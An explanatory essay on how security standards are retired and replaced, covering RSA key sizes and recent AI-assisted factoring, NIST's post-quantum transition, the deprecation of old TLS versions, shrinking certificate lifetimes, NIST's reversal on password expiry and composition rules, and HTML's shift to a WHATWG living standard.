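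Sixteen days after RSA-260 was factored, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that AI agents set both records by adapting existing open-source software to run on graphics processors.

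The method of factoring did not change, and websites use much longer keys. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2048-bit number is about 3.5 × 10^10 times as hard to factor as the 896-bit one. At 30 GPU-years for the smaller number, the larger would take about 10^12 GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs.

NIST handled RSA key sizes better than it handled DES. It stopped accepting 1024-bit keys for new federal signatures after 2013, and by September 2026 nobody had publicly factored a general 1024-bit RSA number. Nadia Heninger, who worked on the 2020 factoring record, said in a UC San Diego news release that researchers need to set such records regularly to keep key-size recommendations current.

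### NIST's schedule for retiring RSA and elliptic curves

A large quantum computer could break RSA even with longer keys, because it could efficiently factor the numbers RSA relies on. It would also break elliptic-curve methods, which do similar jobs with shorter keys. Nobody has built one big enough, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. DES's critics raised the same problem about data that stays sensitive. In 2024 NIST published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods designed to withstand quantum computers, so this time a successor was available before the old methods had to be retired.

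NIST's draft schedule of November 2024 would deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve signatures at the 112-bit strength level after 2030, meaning that users could continue at their own risk, and disallow these signatures at every strength level after 2035. Earlier guidance had planned to ban the 112-bit level from January 2031. A document from NAESB, a North American energy standards board, reproduces NIST's explanation that it dropped the 2031 ban because organisations would be moving to post-quantum methods in the same period. The ban could have made them replace their systems twice. The change shows that an agency can relax an announced end date before it arrives.

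*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) came out in final form on 27 October 2026. It deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods at all approved key sizes after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and keeps 2035 as the date after which NIST disallows them. Federal agencies have earlier milestones, 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). The report does not deprecate AES, and NIST's Regenscheid (2026) had confirmed in March that ciphers of this type with at least 128 bits of security remain approved.

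Five weeks after the report, a threat emerged from a different source. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum methods, citing discoveries by AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They have not published their methods. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

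Outside experts disagree about which methods are in danger. According to *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the NSA's list of algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger sizes. If Valsorda is right, NIST's dates for those curves were obsolete within weeks of publication, because NIST had planned them around quantum computers.

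The replacements also carry some risk. NIST's two main post-quantum standards both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some problems of this kind. A panel of cryptographers found in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, against the actual standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which already need far more than anyone can carry out. The panel still expects the attack to improve. It advised organisations to continue the transition, choose the highest security level each application can support, and build systems that let them replace a single method quickly. It also urged NIST to standardise methods based on other kinds of mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

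## Web security: old versions of TLS that stayed in use

Transport Layer Security (TLS), originally called SSL, is the protocol that protects web pages whose addresses begin with "https". Version 1.0 came out in 1999, 1.1 in 2006, 1.2 in 2008 and 1.3 in 2018. A bank that wanted to drop DES had to wait for its partners to drop it too, but the designers of TLS avoided this problem by letting each pair of computers negotiate which version to use. People could start using each new version without switching off the previous one, so it was easy to begin upgrading, but there was little pressure to remove the old versions.

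### How a browser and a server agree on a version

Up to TLS 1.2, the browser began a connection by telling the server the highest version it supported and sending a list of cipher suites. A cipher suite is a named combination of methods for agreeing on a key, encrypting the data and detecting changes to it. The server replied with the highest version that both sides supported and one suite from the browser's list. It normally also sent a certificate, a file in which a company that the browser trusts vouches for the site's public key. The two sides then agreed on a secret key. Finally, each sent a check value calculated from all the earlier messages, so that both would notice if someone on the network had altered them.

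A browser that supported TLS 1.2 would use 1.2 with a modern server and 1.0 with an old one, and neither owner had to know anything about the other's equipment. TLS therefore did not need an order or a date on which the older version stopped working, both of which the ARPANET had needed for its switch to TCP/IP in 1983.

But someone eventually had to remove the old versions, and the first shop or browser maker to do so risked losing users. Leaving them on also seemed fairly harmless, because two modern computers should always choose a better version.

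### Export-grade keys in 2015

This reasoning failed badly in 2015. US export rules had once limited the strength of encryption in software sold abroad, so SSL and TLS 1.0 included deliberately weak cipher suites with public keys of at most 512 bits. Researchers first factored an RSA key of that size in 1999. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, and TLS 1.1 explicitly deprecated the weak suites. Mainstream browsers stopped offering them, but *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) reports that many servers still accepted them.

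A research team tested eight TLS software libraries and found serious flaws in six. One flaw, which the team named FREAK, let an attacker on the network force a connection to use an export-grade RSA key that the browser had not requested. By then researchers could factor such a key within hours on rented computers.

On 3 March 2015, the day the flaw became public, 26.3 percent of all HTTPS servers still accepted export-grade RSA, according to daily scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015). The figure was 36.7 percent among servers with certificates that browsers trusted, but 9.6 percent among the million most popular domains, perhaps because busier sites had staff who looked after their settings.

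A second flaw, Logjam, affected Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. This time the weakness was in the protocol itself, so even a browser that followed the standard correctly could be vulnerable. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that in scans from March 2015, 8.4 percent of 539,000 secure sites among the million most popular domains accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman, as did 4.9 percent of 14.3 million servers with trusted certificates.

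Hardly anyone still needed the export suites, whereas DES had lasted because people depended on it. Many operators removed the suites once the flaws were public. In later scans by Durumeric and colleagues, the share of trusted servers accepting export-grade RSA fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent, although the share among popular domains fell only to 8.5 percent. Adrian told Threatpost in 2016 that the repair was "not difficult" and that about 1 percent of servers still supported the export-grade Diffie-Hellman suites. Neglect seems to explain most of the fifteen-year delay better than the difficulty of the repair does.

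TLS 1.1 had dropped the weak suites in 2006, but a new version does not change servers that still run the old one. Adrian and colleagues draw a different lesson, about deliberately weakening encryption. The designers of the export limits had meant for only the NSA to be able to break such keys, but after two decades of better algorithms and faster computers, university researchers could break them too.

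### The payment-card deadline

In April 2015 the payment-card industry tried to set an end date for SSL and "early TLS", meaning version 1.0. The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by five card companies including Visa and MasterCard, publishes PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle card payments. Version 3.1 of the standard gave merchants 14 months to change, stating that neither protocol would count as a security control after 30 June 2016.

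That December, six months before the deadline, the council postponed it to 30 June 2018. In *PCI Security Standards Council Revises Date for Migrating Off Vulnerable SSL* (2015), the council's general manager, Stephen Orfei, said the migration was technically simple, as the council had expected, but merchants, payment processors and banks kept raising business problems. American shops were also introducing chip cards, browsers were dropping an old signature method, and mobile payments had their own requirements. The council wanted to protect merchants from data theft, but "not at the expense of turning away business". Its chief technology officer added that some payment companies served thousands of international customers, all with different configurations.

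David Picotte of the security company Rapid7 gave a blunter explanation, telling eWEEK that the council did not want most merchants to become non-compliant suddenly because time had run out. This is plausible, since banks would find it hard to enforce a rule that most businesses break.

The extension did not apply equally to everyone. Gray (2015), in *Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS*, sets out the revised rules:

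- Payment processors and other service providers still had to offer TLS 1.1 or later by June 2016.
- New systems that did not depend on the old protocols had to use TLS 1.1 or later.
- Existing systems had until June 2018.
- Payment terminals could continue after that if someone verified that no known attack worked against them.

The audits needed adjusting too. Merchants had to pass scans by approved companies, which flagged any flaw with a severity score of 4.0 or more. Some SSL flaws scored 4.3, and the only known fix was to stop using SSL. Until the new deadline, a merchant could give the scanning company a plan for reducing the risk and completing the migration, and the company would record an exception.

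Splitting the deadline was sensible because it stopped the number of dependent systems from growing and made sure that merchants who were ready to move had a processor that could serve them. NIST had done something similar in 1999, when it allowed single DES only for older systems. But the extension left customers of the slower merchants without better protection for up to two more years. Gray calls the weaknesses serious and warns merchants not to wait, but a merchant that had hurried to meet the first deadline could reasonably conclude that it need not hurry next time.

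By June 2018, the council's minimum version, TLS 1.1, was itself almost ten years out of date. The council had partly allowed for this by requiring "a secure version of TLS (as defined by NIST)". Like an undated reference, this wording allowed the minimum to rise when NIST's advice changed.

### Formal retirement in 2021

The IETF, which publishes TLS, took even longer. It had recommended TLS 1.2 since 2008 but did not formally retire versions 1.0 and 1.1 until March 2021, when it published *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (RFC 8996; Moriarty and Farrell, 2021). This document changed the IETF's guidance on using the old versions from "should not" to "must not".

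There were several technical reasons to retire TLS 1.0 and 1.1. TLS 1.0 required every product to support a cipher suite based on Triple DES. Both versions also relied on SHA-1, a function that condenses a message into a short fingerprint, to detect tampering with a connection's opening messages. An attacker could defeat this check with about 2^77 operations, roughly two million times the number of DES keys but still too few to be secure by modern standards. Neither version let the two sides choose a stronger function for this purpose, so the only remedy was a newer version of TLS.

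RFC 8996 had to amend 84 earlier documents, most of which cited TLS 1.0 or 1.1 in their own requirements. They covered subjects including email, internet telephony and calendars. Some recommended TLS 1.0 as "the most widely deployed version", which had once been true. Nearly all these documents belonged to the IETF, so it could correct them together, as it could not with laws and audit checklists that cite a standard. It did not do so until 13 years after it had replaced the old versions.

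When the IETF retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in RFC 8996 in 2021, the change was already well under way. Many government and industry rules prohibited the old versions, and at least one widely used software library was about to drop them. Moriarty and Farrell, who wrote the RFC, hoped it would give developers another argument for ending support. An earlier retirement could have provided that argument when developers needed it more, but the IETF cannot make anyone upgrade, and operators who complied would have cut off systems that could not use TLS 1.2. RFC 8996 acknowledges that this was still a problem in 2021 and leaves operators to weigh the security risk against the lost connections.

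### Why TLS 1.3 presents itself as version 1.2

While the old versions stayed in use, new ones became harder to introduce. Under the original rule, a server that received an unfamiliar, higher version number was supposed to reply with the highest version it supported. Many servers broke off the connection instead, as did some middleboxes, which are devices such as firewalls that inspect traffic between the browser and the server.

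These faults had gone unnoticed because ten years passed between TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3. A server that rejects every version above 1.2 works normally until a browser offers one, so its maker can sell it for years without learning of the mistake. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, call the design of version negotiation in TLS objectively sound and blame its failure on incorrect implementations. They say that mechanisms nobody uses fail most often.

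If a new version of a browser fails on even a small share of sites, users will probably blame the browser. Browsers used to handle such failures by retrying with the new feature switched off, but this let an attacker force the connection back to weaker protection by deliberately causing a failure.

The designers of TLS 1.3 worked around the faulty equipment. The field that used to give the browser's highest version now always contains the number for TLS 1.2, and the browser lists the versions it supports in a separate part of the message. An old server ignores that part, as it should, and continues with 1.2. A new server reads it and chooses 1.3, but its reply also has 1.2 in the old field, so the connection looks like TLS 1.2 to a firewall that checks only that field.

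This got TLS 1.3 into use, but servers could have come to reject unfamiliar values in the new list too. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) describes a technique to prevent this, and compares an unused option to a joint that has rusted shut. GREASE reserves 16 version numbers that will never refer to a real version, along with similar meaningless values for cipher suites and other options. A browser picks some of these at random and mixes them into its lists. A correct server ignores them, but a faulty one breaks the connection, so its maker discovers the fault while there are still few copies to repair.

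The random choice makes it harder for a programmer to rely on code that ignores one fake value and rejects everything else unfamiliar. Benjamin also advises against varying the fake values too much between connections, because if a server failed only occasionally, the browser's automatic retry might succeed and hide the fault.

GREASE would not have worked on the old version field, which held only one number. A browser can add a meaningless entry to a list, but claiming a meaningless highest version would mislead a correct server. The workaround in TLS 1.3, which has browsers send a list of versions, therefore also made version negotiation testable.

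Thomson and Pauly note that GREASE's random values can show that a server ignores what it does not recognize, but not that a real new feature would work. The technique also works only if enough companies are willing to risk some failed connections. It has found faults in TLS, but its value elsewhere is unproven. Thomson and Pauly prefer protocols that use their extension mechanism constantly, as email does with its headers. Mail programs receive unfamiliar headers all the time, so one that could not handle them would fail almost at once.

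Later repairs are possible but take far more work. For years, operators of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, had used a workaround for servers that mishandled an extension. In 2019 they removed it together on an agreed date. Coordinating this took enormous effort, and a small number of servers that nobody had fixed became unreachable for most users.

### Certificates that expire by themselves

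The certificates that websites present to browsers have always contained an expiry date. Once that date has passed, a browser warns the user or refuses to connect. No auditor is involved, and the company that issued the certificate cannot extend it, so the site has to get a new one.

The maximum lifetime is now being cut in steps. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers set common rules, approved the schedule in April 2025. DigiCert, a large issuer, lists the limits:

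| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 to 14 March 2027 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 to 14 March 2029 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The 200-day limit is therefore in force in December 2026, and some issuers are shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) announces that the default lifetime of its certificates will fall from 90 to 64 days on 10 February 2027. Customers can already choose 45-day or six-day certificates, and 45 days will be the default by 2028.

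Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) explains that a shorter lifetime limits the damage when someone steals a site's private key. If the theft is equally likely on any day and nobody notices it, the thief can use the key for an average of 199 days with a 398-day certificate and about 24 days with a 47-day one. Rule changes also take effect sooner. If issuers stopped using a weak signature method under the 47-day limit, the last website certificate signed with it would expire within seven weeks.

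In 2020, issuers refused to shorten certificate lifetimes voluntarily, and Apple imposed a 398-day limit on them (Ristić, 2025, *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty seven days*). Apple could do this because issuers cannot easily sell certificates that its devices reject. Issuers resisted much less in 2025, when 25 of the 30 that took part in a ballot voted for shorter lifetimes (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*).

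The Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained because it thought the last step, from 100 days to 47, was too drastic. A site that has to renew about eight times a year needs software to do it. In its voting statement, quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, TWCA warned that some sites without such software might give up encryption. Browsers make this more tempting than it should be, since they usually show a milder warning for an unencrypted site than for one with an expired certificate. The gradual schedule gives those sites time to automate, but some may never do so.

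Frequent renewal is practical because an issuer's computer can do the basic check within seconds. It confirms that the applicant controls the domain, for example by looking for a particular file on the site. The ballot text in *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) also cuts the time for which an issuer may reuse an earlier check of this kind, from 398 days to 10. Such frequent expiry would be much harder to enforce if each renewal needed weeks of expert work, which a serious test of an AI model can require.

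## Passwords: composition and expiry rules that audits preserved

Many organisations made their staff choose a new password every 90 days, even though people who have to replace a password often just change one character of the old one. They also required a capital letter, a digit and a symbol. Newspapers usually trace both rules to a 2004 NIST guideline. NIST has since reversed its advice, but many organisations still enforce the rules. Frequent expiry suits website certificates better, because software can generate each new key from scratch.

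### What the 2004 guideline required

*Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2004), also known as SP 800-63, set four levels of assurance for people logging in to federal systems over a network. NIST wrote it for federal agencies, and anyone else could use it voluntarily, according to the January draft, *Recommendation for Electronic Authentication* (2004).

Passwords alone were enough for the two lower levels. At Level 1, someone guessing at the log-in page could have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding a particular user's password during the password's lifetime. At Level 2, the limit was 1 in 16,384. These limits were performance-based because an agency could meet them with longer passwords or by locking accounts after a few failed attempts.

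To check whether it met the limit, an agency had to know how hard its users' passwords were to guess. An appendix offered an estimate in bits, where a password of *k* bits is supposedly as hard to guess as a random choice among 2^*k* possibilities:

- The first character counts for 4 bits, the next seven for 2 bits each, the ninth to the twentieth for 1.5 bits each, and any others for 1 bit each.
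- A rule requiring capitals and non-alphabetic characters adds 6 bits.
- Checking passwords against a large dictionary of common ones adds up to 6 bits.

An eight-character password therefore scores 18 bits, or 30 if the system applies both rules. At 30 bits, Level 2 allows 2^30 ÷ 2^14 = 65,536 wrong guesses. The composition rule was an easy way to raise the score, because it added 6 bits, as many as lengthening the password from eight characters to twelve.

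The character scores came from experiments by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in which people guessed the next letter of an English text. NIST had little else to use. Burr and colleagues admitted that they did "not have much data on the passwords users choose", and called the method a "very rough rule of thumb". They also predicted that people would respond to composition rules by putting a capital at the start, adding punctuation at the end, or replacing an "s" with a dollar sign.

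The appendix contains no 90-day rule. It mentions regular password changes only in two worked examples, with intervals of two and ten years. In the first, the system locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses, so an attacker gets 4,380 guesses in two years. The password in that example has an estimated 30 bits of entropy, so by NIST's arithmetic a user could have kept it for almost 30 years.

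### How the estimate turned into a rule

The trade press soon presented the estimate with more confidence than NIST had. One example is Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005), whose full headline offered "some formulas". Many government and company password policies drew on the guideline. In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues doubted that any other document had influenced such policies as much.

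Regular expiry predates NIST's 2004 appendix. The US Defense Department published a password guideline in 1985, and the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill started expiring passwords every 90 days in January 2003, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *ATN Alters Password Procedure* (2003). Later accounts still credit NIST with the rule. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*, writes that the appendix recommended a change every 90 days. Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions*, write that every edition before 2017 recommended regular expiry, which overstates what the 2004 appendix said. NIST seems to have added its authority to a practice that many administrators already followed.

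### Testing the estimate on leaked passwords

In 2010 Weir and colleagues had the data NIST had lacked. An attacker had stolen more than 32 million passwords from RockYou, which made applications for social networks, and posted them online. The researchers shuffled the passwords and split them into lists of a million. They ranked the passwords in five lists by popularity, then used the ranking to guess the passwords in another. For each minimum length, they made as many guesses per account as NIST's estimate allowed at Level 1.

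| Minimum length | Guesses allowed | Passwords found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 characters | 64 | 3.21% |
| 8 characters | 256 | 6.04% |
| 9 characters | 724 | 7.19% |
| 10 characters | 2,048 | 7.12% |

If the estimate had been right, the attack would have found about 0.1 percent each time. It found 33 to 74 times as many.

The formula failed because it treats all passwords as equally likely, while an attacker tries the popular ones first. If one user in a hundred chooses "123456", a single guess exceeds the Level 1 limit tenfold, however strong the other passwords are. Banning common passwords therefore helped a great deal. With a list of 50,000 banned passwords, the attack found only 0.85 percent of passwords even though NIST's formula now allowed it 4,096 guesses, but this was still almost nine times the limit.

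Users also responded to composition rules much as NIST had predicted. When a password contained a capital and seven letters in a row, the letters were all capitals 54 percent of the time, and only the first was a capital 36 percent of the time. An attacker who tried those two patterns would cover about 90 percent of these cases. Capitals and symbols slowed the attack after its first successes, so requiring them may have had some value. But RockYou's users had mostly used them by choice, and people who do that may also pick better passwords in other ways.

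Weir and colleagues also had no passwords from banks or company networks, where people may take more care. They simulated minimum lengths by discarding shorter passwords rather than observing people choose passwords under a rule. These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but only a very large effect could explain an estimate that was off by a factor of 30 or more.

### Guessing the new password from the old one

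*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010), presented at the same conference in October 2010, was the first large test of expiry. Expiry is supposed to shut out an attacker who has already learned a password, so the researchers wanted to know how often that attacker could work out the next one.

The researchers obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at UNC, where users had to choose a new password every three months. They recovered as many as they could, including at least one password that the user had later replaced for each of 7,752 accounts. They wrote a program that started from an old password and made small changes, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". It could make 534 kinds of change and combine up to three of them. The researchers used four-fifths of the accounts to work out which changes the program should try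 first, and tested it on the rest.

On average, the program found the later password for 41 percent of accounts, in under three seconds each. This assumes an offline attack, in which the attacker can test guesses on their own computer. An attacker at a log-in page gets far fewer attempts, but a shorter search still succeeded for 17 percent of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average. The most successful single change was replacing a 1 with a 2.

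The 41 percent is somewhat inflated, because the study left out accounts whose passwords the researchers could not recover in the first place. If the program had failed on all of those, it would still have succeeded on about 31 percent of all accounts. But with a better list of changes, it would have succeeded on more.

Expiry still stopped this attack in more than half of the accounts, so the case against it depends on whether its drawbacks outweigh that benefit. Other researchers had found that frequent changes led people to write passwords down or pick simpler ones. Zhang and colleagues could not measure this because they had no comparable accounts without expiry. They suggested dropping expiry and asking users for a much stronger password instead.

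Brad Judy of the University of Colorado gave a better argument for expiry in a 2016 mailing-list discussion. Many people use one password everywhere, and Judy thought that people who had to change their university password once or twice a year were unlikely to change all their others to match. A thief who stole a password from a shop's website would then be less likely to get into the university's systems. Checking new passwords against lists of stolen ones addresses part of the same problem without requiring regular changes.

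### Burr's regret and NIST's reversal

NIST was slow to respond. More than a year after Weir and colleagues published their results, its December 2011 revision still had the appendix on entropy, as Morgan noted in *Password scheme design tool* (2011). Earlier that year, Tim Polk, one of the original authors, had called the edition then in force "quite out of date" in Route Fifty's *Options expand for online authentication* (2011).

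The full reversal came in June 2017 with NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which were much like British government guidance from 2015, according to the security research blog Bentham's Gaze. That August, Bill Burr, by then retired, told the Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret." He said that his advice "drives people bananas" and that people still chose poor passwords. Gizmodo reported that his research had relied mostly on a white paper from the 1980s, and Fox News reported him saying that people had misinterpreted his document. Both points seem fair, since the evidence was thin and many readers had ignored the warnings about it.

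NIST strengthened the new advice eight years later, in the edition by Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*. The change is easiest to see in the verbs:

| Edition | Regular changes | Composition rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | "SHOULD NOT require" | "SHOULD NOT impose" |
| 2025 | "SHALL NOT require" | "SHALL NOT impose" |

"Should not" discourages a practice but allows exceptions, while "shall not" forbids it for anyone who wants to comply. Both editions still require a password change when there is evidence of compromise. NIST has also dropped the old entropy formula, explaining that entropy is hard to estimate for passwords people choose themselves, and now relies mainly on length.

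### The rules in other people's documents

NIST could change only its own text, and by then the rules were also in contracts, university policies and industry standards. In *password length and required reset*, a Virginia Tech contributor posting as randy (2016) told other university security staff that expiry was "an auditor issue not a technical issue". Randy disliked expiry but had to enforce it, and blamed PCI DSS, state rules and two other NIST publications.

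Version 3.2.1 of PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, required a password change every 90 days. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, version 4.0 limited the rule to systems that do not also require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Companies can avoid the 90-day change on those systems too if they use software that continually assesses each account's security and adjusts access to match.

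The PCI council's stated objective is to prevent a thief from using a stolen password indefinitely without anyone noticing (reproduced in WithPCI's *8.3.9 If passwords/passphrases are used as the only authentication factor*). Companies could meet this objective in several ways, but *On PCI DSS v4 and Passwords* observes that they still make users change passwords every 90 days because that is the easiest way to comply.

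The PCI Security Standards Council tightened the rule for one group, payment service providers, which previously only had to advise customers to change their passwords periodically. The council explains that from 31 March 2025, providers whose customers log in with just a password had to either make them change it every 90 days or monitor the accounts. NIST banned regular changes four months later. The two standards give opposite advice about passwords used alone, but a company can satisfy both by adding a second proof of identity.

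UNC shows how slowly an organisation can act even when the evidence comes from its own accounts. The Daily Tar Heel (2013) reported that a committee discussed yearly password changes that January. UNC-Chapel Hill's (2018) policy allowed it to dismiss employees and drop contractors who broke its password rules. The university ended the 90-day cycle and its character requirements only in May 2019, almost nine years after the study by Zhang and colleagues, and it still required a new password every year. Everett (2019), a security architect who had helped them get their data, announced the change and cited NIST and the university's computer scientists.

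Other universities kept the old rules for longer. Apthorpe and colleagues checked the published policies of 135 American and Canadian colleges and found that expiry and composition rules were still common. A 2022 study they cite found that 45 percent of 120 popular websites still required particular types of character. Audits do not explain all of this. In a 2023 study of German companies, which they also cite, some organisations kept expiry because they still believed it worked, while others, for example in finance, had to follow rules that required it.

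A rule that is easy to check can stay in use after it is withdrawn if others have copied it. A security manager who removes a 90-day password expiry setting risks failing an audit, while the benefit of better passwords is hard to demonstrate. The copies usually leave out the original caveats, so readers have little reason to ask whether the evidence still holds. A pass mark for an AI capability test would be just as easy to copy into contracts, and it could also stay in use after the people who set it had withdrawn it.

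PCI DSS shows that the way one standard borrows from another matters. The council tied the minimum version of TLS to NIST's advice, but it wrote a fixed password expiry period of 90 days into the standard, and that period stayed the same when NIST changed its advice.

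## The web: HTML as a continuously updated text, and accessibility rules fixed in law

The web has both moving and fixed requirements, as the payment-card standard does, but on a much larger scale. HTML, the language used to write web pages, no longer has numbered versions, and its editors can change the text on any day. W3C publishes guidelines for making web pages usable by people with disabilities. American law has adopted particular editions of these, so public bodies have had to follow old editions for years after newer ones came out.

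### A successor that browsers never adopted

In HTML, tags mark a piece of text as, for example, a heading or a link. W3C published version 4.01 in December 1999 and then stopped updating it, because it wanted the web to move to XML, a stricter way of writing tags. If an author forgets a closing tag in HTML, the browser infers what the author meant and still shows the page. A program that reads XML has to stop at such a mistake.

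XHTML 2 was supposed to complete the move. *XHTML 2.0 Working Draft Published*, W3C's 2002 announcement of the first draft, described the language as "not intended to be backward compatible" with HTML 4. Authors would have had to rewrite their pages in a language that browsers could not yet display, and browser makers would have had to support a language that almost no pages used.

In June 2004 two browser makers, Opera and Mozilla, asked a W3C workshop to extend HTML gradually instead. They lost the vote 14 to 8, according to W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*. Ian Hickson, who helped present the case for compatibility, wrote that every browser maker in the room favoured some version of the proposal, but other members easily outnumbered them. The only sustained applause of the day came when someone suggested dropping HTML from the plan. W3C still needed the browser makers to put XHTML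 2 into use, though it could publish the standard without their support.

People from Apple, Mozilla and Opera then founded the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) to continue developing HTML. According to O'Reilly, no major browser had implemented XHTML 2 by October 2006. That month Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and W3C's director, admitted that the attempt to switch everyone to XML had failed, "largely because the browsers didn't complain" about the old pages (quoted in *Reinventing HTML*). In 2009, W3C announced the end of XHTML 2. *An epitaph for the web standard xhtml 2* quotes a Microsoft manager as saying that the company had never heard a strong request for XHTML 2 from developers or customers.

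### How the Living Standard changes

WHATWG called its text HTML5 until January 2011, when it dropped the number. It now publishes HTML as a "Living Standard", a single document that an editor keeps updating. Under WHATWG's *Workstream Policy*, only the editor and any deputies may change the text, but anyone can publicly propose a change.

Before a change to HTML is adopted, the WHATWG checklist requires that at least two implementers are interested and none are opposed. In practice, the implementers are mostly Google, Mozilla and Apple, which make the three main browser engines (Chromium, Gecko and WebKit), the programs that turn HTML into a visible page. Someone must also write tests that any browser maker can run, and file a bug report for each engine that does not yet behave as the new text requires.

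The "nomodule" attribute went through this process. It lets an author include a script for old browsers that new ones skip. WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017) reports that before the editor added the attribute to the standard, all the browser makers had indicated support and WebKit's developers were already contributing code and tests. WHATWG had made tests part of the process because browsers had sometimes never implemented changes that everyone had agreed on, and editors had to undo those changes. The WHATWG editor Anne van Kesteren writes in *Working mode* that "we're writing fiction" without working agreement between browsers.

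These conditions protect well against the mistake NIST made when it made OSI protocols compulsory on fixed dates, whether or not products existed. They are weaker than a requirement for finished software, because two companies can express interest and then take years to build the feature. The process also suited small changes better than large ones. In 2025 WHATWG added an optional series of stages for bigger features, from a description of the problem at stage 0 to full inclusion at stage 4, with each stage requiring more agreement than the last (WHATWG, 2025).

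About every six months, the editor publishes a snapshot called a Review Draft, which leaves out any passage still in dispute. The snapshots are mainly for patent review. Companies that take part in WHATWG promise to license their relevant patents free of charge, and each snapshot gives them a fixed text to check and a limited time to exclude a patent from the promise.

### The end of the rival texts

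W3C had returned to HTML after 2006 and worked from WHATWG's text, but it still wanted a finished version. It took its own copy through its formal stages and published it as HTML5 in October 2014, while WHATWG kept editing the original. Web developers then had two documents, each published as the definition of HTML.

The conflict peaked in April 2018, when Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla opposed W3C's plan to approve a new version of the DOM, the standard for how scripts read and change a page. W3C had hundreds of other members, but the new version made no progress and browsers did not implement it, according to *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*.

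On 28 May 2019 W3C and WHATWG agreed to keep a single version of the HTML and DOM standards, which WHATWG maintains. W3C stopped publishing its own versions, but its members can still raise problems and write tests, and W3C may endorse a WHATWG Review Draft as a W3C Recommendation. Either side can end the agreement if a disagreement persists. In 2021 the two organisations extended the agreement to more documents, which W3C may endorse but does not have to (W3C, 2021).

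### Browser makers' control, and the lack of a fixed text

Critics of the agreement objected that it gave a few browser makers full control. The four companies on WHATWG's Steering Group hear appeals against an editor's decisions and can remove the editor. Other companies can join the group only if they make a browser engine with a substantial following. Microsoft still has its seat, although its browser has used Google's engine since 2020.

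The removal of XSLT from browsers shows how this control can affect people who run websites. XSLT, a language from 1999, turns XML data into readable web pages. Chromium's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* explains that few sites still used it in browsers and that the ageing software behind it had caused serious security flaws. Nobody had maintained that software for about six months of 2025. In *Removing XSLT from the browser* (2025), Norman Tovey-Walsh objected that removal would break thousands of pages at the software company Saxonica alone, and said the web was moving towards a browser monoculture. The web developer Eric Meyer, in *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* (2025), disputed the charge that Google had acted alone. WHATWG had moved the proposal to stage 3, which indicates broad agreement.

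Chrome switched XSLT off on 17 November 2026. Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026) reports a check of 50 well-known New Zealand websites. The reporters could read the sitemaps of 36. Nine of those had used XSLT to make the list of pages presentable, and visitors who opened them now saw raw code. Search engines were unaffected. The security reasons for the change were good and the damage in that sample was slight, but the owners of those pages had no vote on the change.

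Browser makers had this power before the agreement, because they could defeat a standard by ignoring it, as they did with XHTML 2. WHATWG's rules improve on this by requiring them to state their objections in public before the text changes. The rules are less help to a group that wants something browser makers have no interest in building.

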